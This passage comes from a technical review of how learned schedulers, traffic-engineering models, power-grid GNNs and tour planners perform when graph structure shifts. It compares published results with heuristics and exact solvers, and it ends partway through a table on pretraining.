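The table also has no baseline to show whether both specialists are good or both are poor. A policy trained on a mixture of shapes would have helped, and so would a classical heuristic, such as the greedy rule inside the reward. The rule's estimate before the first decision is the makespan it would achieve on the whole job, so the training environment already computes this baseline.

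Both specialists may produce schedules that are far from the best possible. The aligned and non-aligned regimes use the same distribution of machine speeds. In the aligned regime, choosing a fast machine also saves energy, so nothing discourages a policy from being fast. But both specialists take about 30% longer on long-path jobs in the aligned regime than in the non-aligned one. Unless the jobs or machines differ in some other way, this suggests much more room for improvement than the 4% gap between the specialists.

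### Why the specialists differ

Most of the paper's discussion is about priorities, which it explains differently from the abstract. The long-path specialist tends to save time, while the wide specialist tends to save energy. Hattay and colleagues attribute this to the different states each visited in training.

The paper's account of which states matter is inconsistent. According to the text, training on long-path jobs concentrates on states with low parallelism, where energy-saving choices matter, while training on wide jobs shifts towards high parallelism, where time-saving choices are available. Taken literally, this means the long-path specialist should save energy and the wide specialist should save time, which is the opposite of the paper's results. The caption of the accompanying figure reverses the states, with long-path training visiting high-parallelism states and wide training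 visiting lower ones. The caption's version fits the results, but it seems odd that a chain should offer more parallelism than a wide job.

The measure of parallelism may explain the disagreement. The figure's axis is a normalised index, described as ready tasks per level divided by the job's width. If this means the number of ready tasks divided by the width, the chain of eight always scores 1, because it has one ready task and a width of 1. The fan of eight's score is 1/6 at the source, rises to 1 at the start of the parallel stage and then falls as the scheduler assigns tasks, averaging about 0.48 over the eight decisions. The caption could then be correct, but a high score would no longer mean that the policy has many tasks to choose from, so the argument about time-saving choices would lose its basis.

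Slack is a simpler explanation. Suppose one of the fan's six parallel tasks needs two units of work and the other five need one. The five short tasks can run at half speed without delaying the sink. In the chain, any task that runs at half speed adds a unit to the makespan. A policy trained on wide jobs would therefore learn that slow, efficient machines often don't delay the job, while one trained on chains would learn that they do. Hattay and colleagues didn't test this either.

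Priorities aren't needed to explain the results in three of the four regimes. When all machines are equally fast, placement can't change the makespan, so both specialists can learn only to save energy. The long-path specialist is still the worse policy on long-path jobs, the shape it was trained on, where it uses 3.7% more energy than the wide specialist. In the aligned regime, where speed and efficiency go together, the wide specialist is better on both makespan and energy for both shapes. This contradicts the paper's concluding remark that the long-path specialist works well in that regime. With equal power, the long-path specialist is faster on both shapes and uses the same energy.

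Only the non-aligned regime shows a real trade-off. On both shapes, the long-path specialist is faster and the wide specialist uses less energy. Makespan and energy are also less correlated across saved versions of the policies, at 0.49 on long-path jobs and 0.82 on wide ones, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 in the aligned regime. The same objective can therefore produce different priorities when the training graphs differ. This matters when choosing training jobs for a scheduler, but it can happen without a faulty embedding.

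### Earlier failures on changed workloads

Learned schedulers have failed much more clearly in older experiments. Decima, a scheduler for Spark clusters, is the best-known case. Mao and colleagues trained versions of it on job streams with different arrival rates, then tested them with a new job every 45 seconds on average. The jobs always came from the same 22 database queries, so the shapes of their graphs didn't change.

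| Scheduler | Average job completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Decima, trained at 45-second intervals | 65.4 |
| Decima, trained on mixed intervals, with the interval as an input | 76.6 |
| Decima, trained on mixed intervals | 82.3 |
| Best hand-tuned heuristic | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained at 75-second intervals | 104.8 |

The version trained on a quiet cluster took 60% longer than the version trained at the test's arrival rate, and 15% longer than the heuristic. Training on a mix of rates let Decima beat the heuristic by 10%, or by 16% when the policy also received the interval between jobs as an input. Mao and colleagues attributed the loss to the policy, which had become tuned to a certain arrival rate, though Decima's embedding of the whole cluster also sums over more jobs than in training, because more jobs wait at once on a busier cluster.

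Another of their experiments supports that interpretation. When they trained Decima with 10 jobs and tested it with 150, the average completion time rose only from 3,290 to 3,540 seconds, or 7.6%. Training with a tenth as many worker processes as in the test raised it by 3%. If larger sums in the cluster embedding were the main problem, a fifteenfold increase in jobs should have raised the completion time more.

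A policy can also fail because its strategy suits only the training conditions. When Decima was trained on batches, where all jobs arrive together, it learned to put off large jobs, which gives the lowest average completion time for a batch. When jobs keep arriving, the large ones may never run, and at loads above 65% the batch-trained version did worse than the tuned heuristic.

Mao and colleagues tested the encoder separately by training it to output critical paths on random DAGs. After about 150 training iterations, it identified the node with the longest critical path almost perfectly on DAGs it had not seen. An encoder without the second learned function, which is applied after the sum, never became reliable. The test shows that Decima's encoder can learn the right quantity when trained on the correct answers, but not that it learns this quantity from rewards or would still get it right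 on a family of graphs unlike those in training.

The encoder matters to Decima's decisions. When the researchers removed it and gave the scorers each stage's raw features, the policy became unstable as the load increased. They also trained the full system on the first half of a record of about 20,000 jobs from Alibaba's production clusters and tested it in simulation on the second half. Many of these jobs have complex graphs, some with hundreds of stages. Decima's average job completion time was 32% lower than the best competing heuristic's. However, jobs from one company's clusters probably have similar shapes over time, so this result is stronger evidence that Decima can handle new graphs than that it can handle new kinds of graph.

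### Worse than choosing at random

The sharpest failure comes from a test in which the job's shape changed. In *Geometric deep reinforcement learning for dynamic DAG scheduling*, Grinsztajn, Beaumont and colleagues (2020) trained a GNN policy to schedule the Cholesky factorisation, a standard computation on large matrices. Dividing the matrix into more tiles produces a bigger job with more parallel work. They used three sizes, with 21, 121 and 817 tasks and parallelism ratios of about 1.6, 3.4 and 9.4. The policy ran the tasks on four identical processors, and each task's features included the length of the critical path ahead of it.

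The table gives makespans. The longest-path rule is a classical heuristic that always starts the ready task with the most work ahead of it.

| Test job | Trained on 21 tasks | Trained on 121 tasks | Trained on 817 tasks | Longest-path rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 tasks | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74.8 |
| 121 tasks | 215 | 163 | 175 | 160 | 196.5 |
| 817 tasks | 911 | 805 | 792 | 787 | 832.9 |

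The policy trained on the smallest job was slower on each larger job than the policy trained on that job, taking 32% longer on the 121-task job and 15% longer on the 817-task job. On both, it was 9% slower than choosing tasks at random. The policy trained on the 817-task job took 7% longer on the 121-task job than the policy trained on that job. Grinsztajn and colleagues' description of the transfer as very effective is fair only for the policy trained on the 121-task job, which came within 2% of the 817-task policy on the 817-task job.

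A policy can learn little from the 21-task job. The job's critical path takes 74 units of time, so no schedule can be shorter, and random choice already achieves 74.8. A policy therefore gets almost no reward for choosing well. Each published result is for the best of ten trained policies, but if most of the ten score 74, selecting the best does little to rule out a bad one.

The policy may even have learned a harmful habit of leaving processors idle, which it can choose to do. In an optimal schedule for the smallest job, the four processors are busy only 39% of the time, so an unnecessary pause usually doesn't delay the finish. In the best schedule in the table for the largest job, they are busy 97% of the time, and nearly every pause delays the finish. A habit of pausing would explain how the policy did worse than random choice, though Grinsztajn and colleagues don't report how often it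 paused.

This explanation does not involve the encoder. In one test on the 121-task job, the policy's input left out all tasks that were not yet ready. It had only indirect information about them, from each ready or running task's number of successors and the critical path ahead of it. It still reached a makespan of 163, the same as a policy whose input extended one level further, so scheduling this job well required very little message passing. The embeddings of the larger jobs may still have been faulty, since tasks in them have more successors than any in the smallest job, but the experiment can't show whether they were.

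### How much there is to lose

Even on familiar jobs, learned schedulers often have only a modest lead over heuristics. *Learning to Schedule DAG Tasks* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2021) used a GNN to add ordering constraints to a job before passing it to a heuristic. This shortened the critical-path heuristic's schedules by an average of 2% to 12%, depending on the tasks' running times and resource needs. In two of six settings, the Tetris heuristic was still better on average. When the lead is only about 2%, a loss the size of the 4% gap between Hattay and colleagues' specialists would make a simple rule the better choice.

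A policy can also stay ahead of a heuristic on new graphs because a search over many schedules compensates for its mistakes. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) trained two schedulers on two families of random graphs and tested them on those two and three others. The network was a transformer with attention restricted by the job's graph. On four processors, the two schedulers produced schedules that ran on average 3.46 and 3.48 times as fast as on one, compared with 3.44 for the critical-path heuristic. But each scheduler generated 1,000 schedules per job and kept the best, so its typical schedule could have become much worse without affecting this score. The averages also cover all five families, which could hide a loss on the three new ones.

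Job-shop scheduling, a classic manufacturing problem, gives less room to test policies on graphs of a new shape. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations on different machines, so the dependency graph is always a set of chains. New problems can have more jobs, longer chains or different machine orders, but the chains never branch.

Graph neural networks designed for job shops have not done especially well on branching jobs, even with suitable training. In *A Learning Method with Gap-Aware Generation for Heterogeneous DAG Scheduling*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) adapted a GNN scheduler designed for job shops where each operation has a choice of machines. It beat the best classical heuristic by 1.5% on sets of 30 database queries and by 0.3% on sets of 50, but was 1.9% worse on sets of 100. It also lost to the best heuristic on two of three families of generated graphs. So a learned scheduler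 that trails a heuristic on a new kind of job might have trailed it even without the change.

Zhou and colleagues' own scheduler, WeCAN, did better. They trained it on sets of 30 queries, about 275 tasks in all, and tested it on sets of 150 and 200. Taking its first choice at every step, it beat the best heuristic by 8.5% at the training size and by 9.5% and 9.2% at the larger sizes. When they also raised the number of groups of machines from three to twelve, its lead fell to 5.6% and 6.1%.

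This is strong evidence that a scheduler can handle growth, but each query is a separate graph of 2 to 18 tasks. Adding queries mostly adds copies of familiar neighbourhoods, as duplicating the fan does. WeCAN's encoder also combines tasks by attention, which doesn't inflate the embeddings as the number of tasks grows.

The way the encoder handles dependencies affected schedule quality even without a shift. WeCAN's attention between two tasks depends on the length of the longest path from one to the other. With this encoder, the average sampled schedule was 6.9% better than the best heuristic on sets of 30 queries and 7.8% better on sets of 50. Replacing it with an ordinary graph attention network reduced these margins to 3.0% and 5.2%. A shift that degraded the embeddings could therefore plausibly make schedules several per cent worse.

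### New families with computed features

The clearest recent test across families of graphs uses no GNN. *MoSAIC* (Ahir, Shaik and colleagues, October 2026) fine-tunes a large language model, GPT-5.2, to choose the next task for two processors. The model receives a written description of the job and the ready tasks, including each task's depth, number of children and rank, which is based on the longest path to the end of the job. The description also lists small patterns that recur in the graph, such as a fork followed by a join. An exact solver supplies optimal schedules for training, and reinforcement learning then rewards schedules close to the optimum.

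Some versions of the model were trained without one of the families. The table shows how far their schedules were from the optimum, in per cent, alongside results for the full model and HEFT. HEFT is a classical heuristic that ranks tasks by the longest path ahead of them and puts each on the processor that will finish it first.

| Test jobs | Full model | Family absent from training | HEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
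| Graphs with tight clusters | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Graphs with large hubs | 2.4 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Real programs, after training on generated graphs only | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

On unfamiliar families, the model kept between 73% and 86% of its lead over HEFT. The figure for real programs is uncertain, because the makespans that Ahir and colleagues list for the eight programs put the full model an average of 1.9% from the optimum, not 1.4%. If 1.9% is correct, the loss on real programs would be about the same as on the generated graphs.

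These results don't test message passing, because ordinary code computes the ranks and depths exactly for a graph of any shape, and the model only has to use them to make scheduling decisions. It still does this fairly well on new families, which suggests that scheduling decisions can transfer when the description of the graph stays correct. The results can't show how well a GNN scheduler would do, because a GNN has to compute that description itself, and a language model of this size differs from Decima in much more than its input.

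Two processors also leave limited room for bad decisions. When Ahir and colleagues replaced the priority weights learned from optimal schedules with random ones, the average gap from the optimum rose only from 2.1% to 5.5%. They also report that gains over HEFT are small on chain-like jobs, where few tasks are ready at once and the dependencies fix most of the schedule.

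## Evidence from traffic routing, power grids and tour planning

A scheduler gets a new graph with every job, and a tour planner gets one with every set of stops. The operators of a computer network or a power grid mostly work with a single graph, which changes when a line fails or they add one. Traffic routing, grid operation and tour planning all have exact solvers or strong heuristics, so researchers can measure how far a policy falls short of the best possible answer.

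### Splitting traffic between routes

A wide-area network connects the data centres of a cloud company or the routers of an internet provider. Traffic between two points can usually take several routes, called tunnels, and the operator decides what share goes through each. The usual aim is to keep the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible. Let $D_{st}$ be the traffic from *s* to *t*, $P_{st}$ the tunnels between them, $r_p$ the share of that traffic on tunnel *p*, and *c*(*e*) the capacity of link *e*. The maximum link utilisation (MLU) is then

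$$\text{MLU} = \max_{e} \frac{1}{c(e)} \sum_{s,t}\ \sum_{p \in P_{st},\, p \ni e} D_{st}\, r_p$$

Linear programming finds the lowest possible MLU, but on large networks it is too slow to follow rapid changes in traffic. Learned methods are faster. Researchers score them by normalised MLU, which is the method's MLU divided by the lowest possible one, so a score of 1.11 means an MLU 11% above the optimum.

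Suppose a source sends 12 units of traffic through two tunnels with capacities of 10 and 5. The best split is 8 and 4, which loads both tunnels to 80%. If the second tunnel loses half its capacity, the old split loads it to 160%. The best new split, 9.6 and 2.4, loads both to 96%, so the old split now has a normalised MLU of 1.67. DOTE, an early learned method, takes only the traffic as input, so it would keep the old split.

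*Teal* (2022) takes the network as input, through a GNN that links each tunnel to the edges it uses. It adds a final step of classical optimisation intended to reduce overloads, and was tested on Microsoft traffic data. But its output depends on the order in which the tunnels are listed. In *Transferable Neural WAN TE for Changing Topologies*, AlQiam, Yao and colleagues (2024) shuffled that order on KDL, a 754-node network, and both *Teal* and DOTE performed worse, although the network had not changed.

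AlQiam and colleagues built HARP so that the order of nodes and tunnels can't affect the result. A GNN computes an embedding for each link from the degrees and capacities at its two ends. A transformer then combines the embeddings of the links in each tunnel, and a small neural network computes an initial split of traffic among the tunnels.

HARP then corrects the split over 3 to 14 rounds. In each round, it calculates the load on every link and finds the busiest link in each tunnel. Another small neural network takes that link's embedding and load, the tunnel's traffic demand and the current MLU, and adjusts the tunnel's share. If the tunnel's busiest link is also the busiest in the whole traffic network, the share should go down. This imitates a solver that improves a solution step by step, on the same principle as building the Bellman–Ford algorithm into a neural network for shortest paths.

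### Failed links and gradual change

The best evidence on gradual change comes from recordings, made over several weeks, of a large private network with several tens of nodes and several hundred links. AlQiam and colleagues divided the recordings into 78 periods, starting a new one whenever the set of active nodes changed, the operator added a link, or traffic began to enter or leave at different nodes. By the last period, 20% of the tunnels were new since the first, and 8% of the original tunnels had gone. Link capacities also varied within periods, and a fifth of the links were completely out of service at least once.

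AlQiam and colleagues trained HARP on the first three periods, used the next three to choose settings, and tested it on more than 20,000 snapshots from the other 72. Its MLU was at most 11% above the optimum in 98% of the snapshots and 86% above in the worst one. When they trained HARP on a single period, its MLU was still within 12% of the optimum in 95% of the snapshots, although the worst cases deteriorated more.

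Another test used link failures on GEANT, a European research network with 22 nodes. Each method was trained on real traffic with the network intact, then tested on the failure of each link in turn. HARP's worst result was 17% above the optimum. DOTE was within 10% of the optimum in only 63% of cases and Teal in only 50%, even with a rule that moved traffic off failed tunnels. On the smaller Abilene network, HARP's worst result was 33% above the optimum.

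The rounds of correction explain much of this success. When AlQiam and colleagues tested HARP without them on one of the longest periods, the median MLU rose from 1% to 56% above the optimum. Each round calculates the loads from the current links and capacities, so HARP can respond to a failure even if the link embeddings are imperfect.

Exact solvers also perform worse in practice than these scores suggest, because operators have to work with traffic forecasts. AlQiam and colleagues gave HARP and the commercial solver Gurobi the same forecasts and scored both on the traffic that followed. With the best forecasting method, the median MLU was 2% above the optimum for HARP and 8% above it for Gurobi. HARP had trained on forecasts paired with the real traffic, so it could learn to allow for forecasting errors.

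### A different network altogether

Moving a trained method to another network is a harder test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geminet*, tried this with HARP and with a method of their own that has no learned graph encoder. Geminet gives every link a price. The cost of a tunnel is the sum of the prices of its links, and cheaper tunnels get more traffic:

$$r_p = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_{e \in p} \lambda_e\right)}{\sum_{p' \in P_{st}} \exp\left(-\sum_{e \in p'} \lambda_e\right)}$$

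Here $\lambda_e$ is the price of link *e*. In the example with capacities of 10 and 5, equal prices would send 6 units through each tunnel and overload the second. The right split of 8 and 4 requires the second tunnel's price to be about 0.69 (ln 2) higher than the first's.

A small neural network adjusts the prices over several rounds. For each link, its inputs are the link's current flow, capacity and price, together with the MLU of the whole network. Ordinary arithmetic computes these inputs for any graph, so the neural network doesn't have to represent the graph's structure. As a result, Geminet has only 2.6% as many parameters as HARP on GEANT.

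On a version of GEANT with simulated changes to its nodes, links and capacities, Geminet's average MLU was 12% above the optimum and HARP's was 14% above. In the worst 1% of cases, MLU was at least 28% above the optimum for Geminet and at least 33% above for HARP. The two also did about equally well when links failed.

Liu and colleagues then trained both methods on GEANT and tested them, without further training, on Cogentco, a wide-area network with 197 nodes, and on a data-centre network at Meta with eight groups of machines that all link to one another. Both methods performed noticeably worse on the new networks. Training on Cogentco and testing on the other two gave similar losses, and neither method was consistently better. Liu and colleagues plot the losses but don't give exact figures.

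These networks differed in more than size. Each node has about 3.3 outgoing links in GEANT, 2.5 in Cogentco and 7 in the Meta network. The traffic was recorded for GEANT and Meta but generated by a formula for Cogentco. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from the links and how much from the traffic.

Geminet shows that a method can transfer badly without a faulty graph embedding. Its inputs are correct on every network, but their values can fall outside the range it was trained on. The best size of price adjustment may also differ between networks, since longer tunnels add up more prices.

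Some methods transfer much better to larger networks. *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of under 3% on networks 2 to 20 times as large as those in training. So growth alone doesn't have to cause a large loss, though a larger network can still be similar in structure to the training networks. The losses in the Geminet experiment occurred when density and traffic changed as well as size.

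### Switching connections in a power grid

Power grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how the equipment in a substation is connected. A substation may have two busbars, which are conductors that join generators, customers and line ends. Moving a line end from one busbar to the other reroutes power and changes the graph, so a policy that controls these connections changes its own input graph each time it switches one.

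de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, found that the way the graph represents these connections matters. The usual representation links two pieces of equipment only if they are on the same busbar or at opposite ends of a line. A GNN then can't tell whether a generator without a direct link is on the other busbar, one switch away, or in a different substation. De Jong and colleagues added a second type of edge between equipment on different busbars of the same substation.

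De Jong and colleagues trained both versions of the GNN to copy the choices of search programs that try out possible actions in a simulator. The grid was a standard test system with 14 substations. Training covered the intact grid and six versions with one line out of service. In the unseen configurations, one of two other lines was out. They also trained an ordinary neural network that takes all the measurements as one long list. For comparison, they trained another copy of the improved GNN directly on the two outages left out of the other models' training.

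The first two rows give the percentage of cases where the network chose the same action as the search program. The other rows give the percentage of simulated days without a collapse under the unseen outages.

| Test | Ordinary network | GNN, usual graph | GNN, improved graph | Improved graph, trained on these outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action, familiar configurations | 76.6 | 73.0 | 78.5 | – |
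| Same action, unseen configurations | 34.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| Days completed, network alone | 83.7 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| Days completed, with a simulator check | 87.9 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 95.0 |
| Days completed, with a check and a search | 94.5 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 98.5 |

The GNN with the usual graph was 26 points more accurate than the ordinary network on unseen configurations, but less accurate on familiar ones. The improved graph added another 4 points on unseen configurations. Its advantage over the usual graph was larger on familiar configurations where equipment was split between the busbars, at 64.1% against 54.8%. The two GNNs were nearly equal when everything was on one busbar.

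The unseen outages did much less harm to the improved GNN's control of the grid than to its agreement with the search program. It completed 88.0% of the days with unseen outages, about 5 points less than the 92.7% completed by the GNN trained on those outages. Its agreement with the search program was 16 points lower than that GNN's. Compared with its own results on familiar outages, the improved GNN's agreement fell by 13 points, while the share of days it completed barely changed from 87.8%. That comparison understates the harm to grid control because the unseen outages were easier to handle. A policy that did nothing completed 54.2% of the days with unseen outages and 46.6% of those with familiar ones.

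De Jong and colleagues suggest that several actions are often good enough, so a different choice isn't necessarily harmful. A few difficult days also produce many of the unusual states, which lowers the agreement score more than it lowers the share of days completed.

The simulator check in the table tests a proposed action before the policy takes it. If the action would push a line beyond its limit, the policy does nothing instead. In the last row, one of the search programs also takes over whenever a line is already overloaded. Both additions helped every network, but neither closed the gap to the GNN trained on the new outages. With the improved graph, the check increased the time per decision from about 0.004 seconds to 0.016 seconds, still much less than the 4.7 seconds the full search took.

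These results come from a very small simulated grid with only two unseen outages. Without a check, the improved graph's advantage in days completed is about 2 points, which is close to the variation between runs. The study is still useful because it measures both the network's choices and their effect on the grid.

### Predicting flows on another grid

Most work on larger grids predicts the state of the grid and leaves the choice of action to someone else. A power-flow calculation starts from the demand and the generators' settings and finds the voltages and flows that follow from them. Operators repeat it thousands of times to find out which equipment failures would cause trouble. At every node *i*, called a bus, the power that enters must equal the power that leaves. For active power, the part that does useful work, the mismatch is

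$$\Delta p_i = p_i - |v_i| \sum_j |v_j| \left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the net power supplied at the bus, $|v_i|$ is the size of its voltage, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in voltage angle between buses *i* and *j*. $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the electrical properties of the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. A correct solution makes both mismatches zero.

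In *PF∆*, Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) trained three GNNs for this task on a grid with 118 buses, then tested them on grids with 57 and 500. All three had trouble with the change of grid. Even the best results were far less precise than those of Newton–Raphson, the standard solver, which leaves mismatches of about one millionth.

GNNs trained only on the intact grid also generally did poorly when one or two lines or generators were missing. Adding single outages to the training data improved the results for both single and double outages, so a GNN may need to train on some outages before it can handle others.

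The solver also failed often. The tests included difficult cases near the limit of what the grid can carry, and the solver started each one from the same simple guess. It found a solution in 95.2% of cases with 57 buses, 65.7% with 118, 43.4% with 500 and none with 2,000. Rivera and colleagues had found a solution to every case by another method, so the failures came from the solver and its starting point.

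Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, tried to improve transfer to the 500-bus grid. They trained three GNNs on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses. Training on all three grids worked about as well as training on the best one alone, the 118-bus grid. Both did worse than training on the 500-bus grid itself with the mismatch as the training loss. That loss improved transfer for two of the GNNs, which were otherwise trained only to copy a solver's answers. It did not help the third, whose usual loss already included a penalty for mismatches.

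Randomly changing the lines' electrical properties during training helped most. With the mismatch as the loss, it reduced the third GNN's average error on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% after training on 118 buses. Randomly removing extra lines and generators did not help consistently. Much of that GNN's original error therefore seems to have come from unfamiliar line properties (edge features), not from unfamiliar connections alone. But some of the grids with extra outages may have had no valid solution, so the experiment doesn't show that training on varied connections is useless.

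Errors at single buses could be much larger than the average. In one test the average mismatch was 17, but the mismatch at the worst bus was 775. Such errors matter if an operator uses the predictions to decide what is safe. Suppose a line can carry 100 units and its true flow is 105. A prediction of 95 is only about 10% too low, but the operator would miss the overload. If the true flow were 60, an error of the same size would not affect the decision. Sanghi and colleagues did not test how their predictions would affect such decisions.

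### Choosing how much each generator produces

Optimal power flow is closer to a decision, because the task is to find the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand within the grid's limits. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Arowolo and Cremer, 2025) trains a model that combines a GNN, which passes messages between neighbouring equipment, with a transformer, which exchanges information across the whole grid. The paper measures the percentage difference in cost between the predicted plan and the solver's plan.

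On intact grids with 14 to 2,000 buses, the difference was under 1%. When one line or generator was removed from each test grid and the model was not retrained, the difference stayed under 3% on two collections of test cases. On a third collection, with more varied costs and demand, it rose to 6.9% for the 118-bus grid. Adding 100 of the most expensive outage cases to the training data reduced this to 1.4%.

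The model did far worse on a new grid. After training on five grids with 14 to 500 buses, its costs on a 2,000-bus grid differed from the solver's by 57.4%. Fine-tuning it on a small set of examples from the new grid reduced the difference to 0.47%, compared with 1.40% for a model trained from scratch on the same examples. Training on the smaller grids evidently helped, but the model was accurate on the new grid only after fine-tuning.

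The predicted plans don't fully satisfy the physical equations, so a plan can look cheap because it supplies too little power. On the 2,000-bus grid, the average mismatch in active power was 27 times as large without fine-tuning as with it. A small cost difference is good evidence only if the mismatches are also small or a further calculation has corrected them.

### Planning tours

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Many learned planners build the trip one stop at a time, using a scorer to choose the next stop from those that remain.

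Adding stops changes the graph in different ways depending on how the planner links them. Suppose the stops lie at random in a square of fixed size and each links to its ten nearest neighbours. Going from 100 stops to 10,000 then makes the links about ten times shorter but leaves the number per stop the same, so the main change is in the edge features. If every stop links to every other, each has 9,999 neighbours instead of 99, and attention spreads over many more candidates. Mohsenvand describes this problem for algorithmic networks.

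Early planners were good on small problems. In *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018) trained a separate network for each problem size and tested it on problems of that size. When the planner took its highest-ranked choice at every step, its tours were 0.34% longer than the optimum with 20 stops, 1.76% with 50 and 4.53% with 100. Because tours got worse on larger problems even without a change of size between training and testing, a study of the harm from such a change has to compare a planner trained on smaller problems with one trained on the larger problems.

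*Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) found that planners performing nearly as well as classical solvers on small problems did not generalize to larger ones of practical size. On larger problems, encoders that took the mean or maximum over neighbours did better than those that took the sum. This fits the evidence from generated graphs, where sums caused trouble as the number of neighbours rose.

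More recent planners handle much larger changes in size. *Learning to Reduce Search Space for Generalizable Neural Routing Solver* (2025) describes one trained only on problems with 100 evenly scattered stops. It generalised well to problems with up to a million such stops, and to other arrangements with more than 80,000. At each step, a learned model first narrows the choice to a few promising stops, so the scorer never has to compare all of them. The early planners' failure to scale up was therefore not inherent to learned planners.

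### Checking and repairing an answer

Tours are the easiest of these outputs to check. Any order that visits each stop once is valid, and adding up the distances gives its length. Classical methods can also improve a bad tour. For example, a tour of the corners of a square with sides of length 1 is about 4.83 long if it uses both diagonals, and replacing the diagonals with the two missing sides shortens it to 4. A planner followed by such repairs can produce good final tours even if the tours it proposes get worse, so a score for the repaired tours doesn't show how well the planner transferred.

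A traffic split is also easy to check, because the load on every link follows from simple arithmetic. Finding out how much better the best split would be normally takes a solver. But Liu and colleagues designed Geminet around a mathematical result that also gives a quick lower limit. For any link prices that are not negative and satisfy $\sum_e \lambda_e\, c(e) = 1$,

$$\text{lowest possible MLU} \;\ge\; \sum_{s,t} D_{st} \min_{p \in P_{st}} \sum_{e \in p} \lambda_e$$

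In the example with 12 units of traffic and capacities of 10 and 5, a price of 1/15 on each tunnel gives a lower limit on the MLU of 12/15, or 80%. The split of 8 and 4 reaches this limit, so it is optimal. A limit computed this way is valid on any network, including one where the learned method does badly. An MLU close to the limit shows that the split is good. If the MLU is far above the limit, either the split or the prices are poor, and the operator can call the solver.

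In power grids, detecting a wrong answer is easier than repairing it. Putting the predicted voltages into the balance equations gives the mismatch at every bus without a solver. Correcting a large mismatch takes a further calculation, and the standard solver can fail on hard cases, as it did in more than half of Rivera and colleagues' tests with 500 buses. A simulator can also block a dangerous switching action, but de Jong and colleagues' policy then does nothing, which may not be safe when a line is already overloaded.

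### Recorded data and live control

None of these traffic or power-grid studies put a GNN in control of a live system. The tests on the private wide-area network come closest, because both the traffic and the changes to the network were real. But AlQiam and colleagues replayed recordings, so HARP's traffic splits could not affect later traffic. In a live network, many senders slow down when a link is congested and speed up when it clears, so a new split can change the demand it was computed for.

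The evidence for power grids is further from real operation, because all four studies used standard test grids with generated or simulated conditions. De Jong and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool that the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses to suggest changes to grid connections a day ahead. It covers eight substations, and results from it show that simple switching can reduce line congestion by 10–20%. But it relied on conventional power-flow calculations, and its developers proposed machine learning only to make it faster.

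Travelling-salesman tests leave out much of what a delivery company deals with, such as traffic, late orders and drivers who depart from the plan. They don't measure whether a planner that finds short tours for a million points can also revise a route while the vans are on the road.

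## Repairs and warning signals, and how they have fared

Repairs for topology shift differ mainly in what they require. An operator who has solved examples of the new graphs can retrain on them. If the new graphs are unexpected, only choices made before training can help. Nearly all the trials measure predictions, so they don't show how much a repair would improve a policy's decisions.

### More varied training graphs

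A scheduler that fails on wide jobs because it trained only on chains might do better if its training set included wide jobs. Training on a mix of graphs helped GNNs that rank nodes by centrality, and training on examples of outages helped GNNs that predict power flows. Mixed training also helped Decima, a scheduling policy, but the mix varied only how often jobs arrived, not their shapes. Ahir and colleagues did vary the shapes, but their scheduler uses ordinary code rather than a GNN to describe the graph, so its success on new graph families doesn't show that training on varied shapes would repair a GNN's encoder.

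Training on random graphs helps only if the randomness covers what will change. A scheduler trained on chains of random length, for example, gets no examples of branching, however many chains it trains on. In Sanghi and colleagues' power-flow tests, randomizing line properties during training reduced errors on a larger grid, while randomizing outages didn't help consistently.

Mixup adds variety with less effort, by training a network on blends of two existing examples and their labels, mixed in the same proportion. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov and colleagues ranked six training methods on each dataset (1 is best). On nodes outside the training distribution, Mixup's average rank was 2.1 for the popularity split, against 4.0 for ordinary training. It also ranked better on the locality split (2.4 against 4.1) and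 the density split (3.3 against 4.0).

Mixup did much worse when the size of whole graphs changed. In *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, Niv and Rabin found that mixup lowered one network's accuracy on graphs of unfamiliar size from 84.2% to 74.3%. A blend of two familiar embeddings lies between them, so mixup gives the network little training on embeddings outside the familiar range.

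### Unlabelled graphs from the new setting

The new graphs are often available before anyone knows the right answers for them. Yehudai and colleagues used such graphs to train the encoder on unfamiliar neighbourhoods. Their method builds a "pattern tree" for every node, with the node as the root, its neighbours in the next layer, their neighbours in the layer after that, and so on. The network then learns to predict how many nodes with each feature are in each layer. Ordinary code can compute these counts for any graph, so nobody has to label the graphs.

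If all tasks have the same feature, the counts are the sizes of the layers. For a task in the middle of the chain of eight, the first three layers hold 1, 2 and 4 nodes. For one of the fan's parallel tasks, the layers hold 1, 2 and 12, because each of its two neighbours has six neighbours. An encoder has to process high degrees correctly to predict the 12.

Yehudai and colleagues pretrained networks on this task with both small and large graphs, then trained them on the real task with labels for the small graphs only. The table gives accuracy on the large graphs, in per cent:

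| Dataset | Ordinary training | With pretraining | Change | Standard deviation with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 76.0 | 84.7 | +8.7 | 5.1 |
| IMDB (social) | 55.9 | 61.9 | +6.0 | 3.2 |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 68.9 | 74.8 | +5.9 | 5.7 |
| Twitch (social) | 60.5 | 64.5 | +4.0 | 3.3 |
| Deezer (social) | 41.1 | 44.0 | +2.9 | 7.7 |
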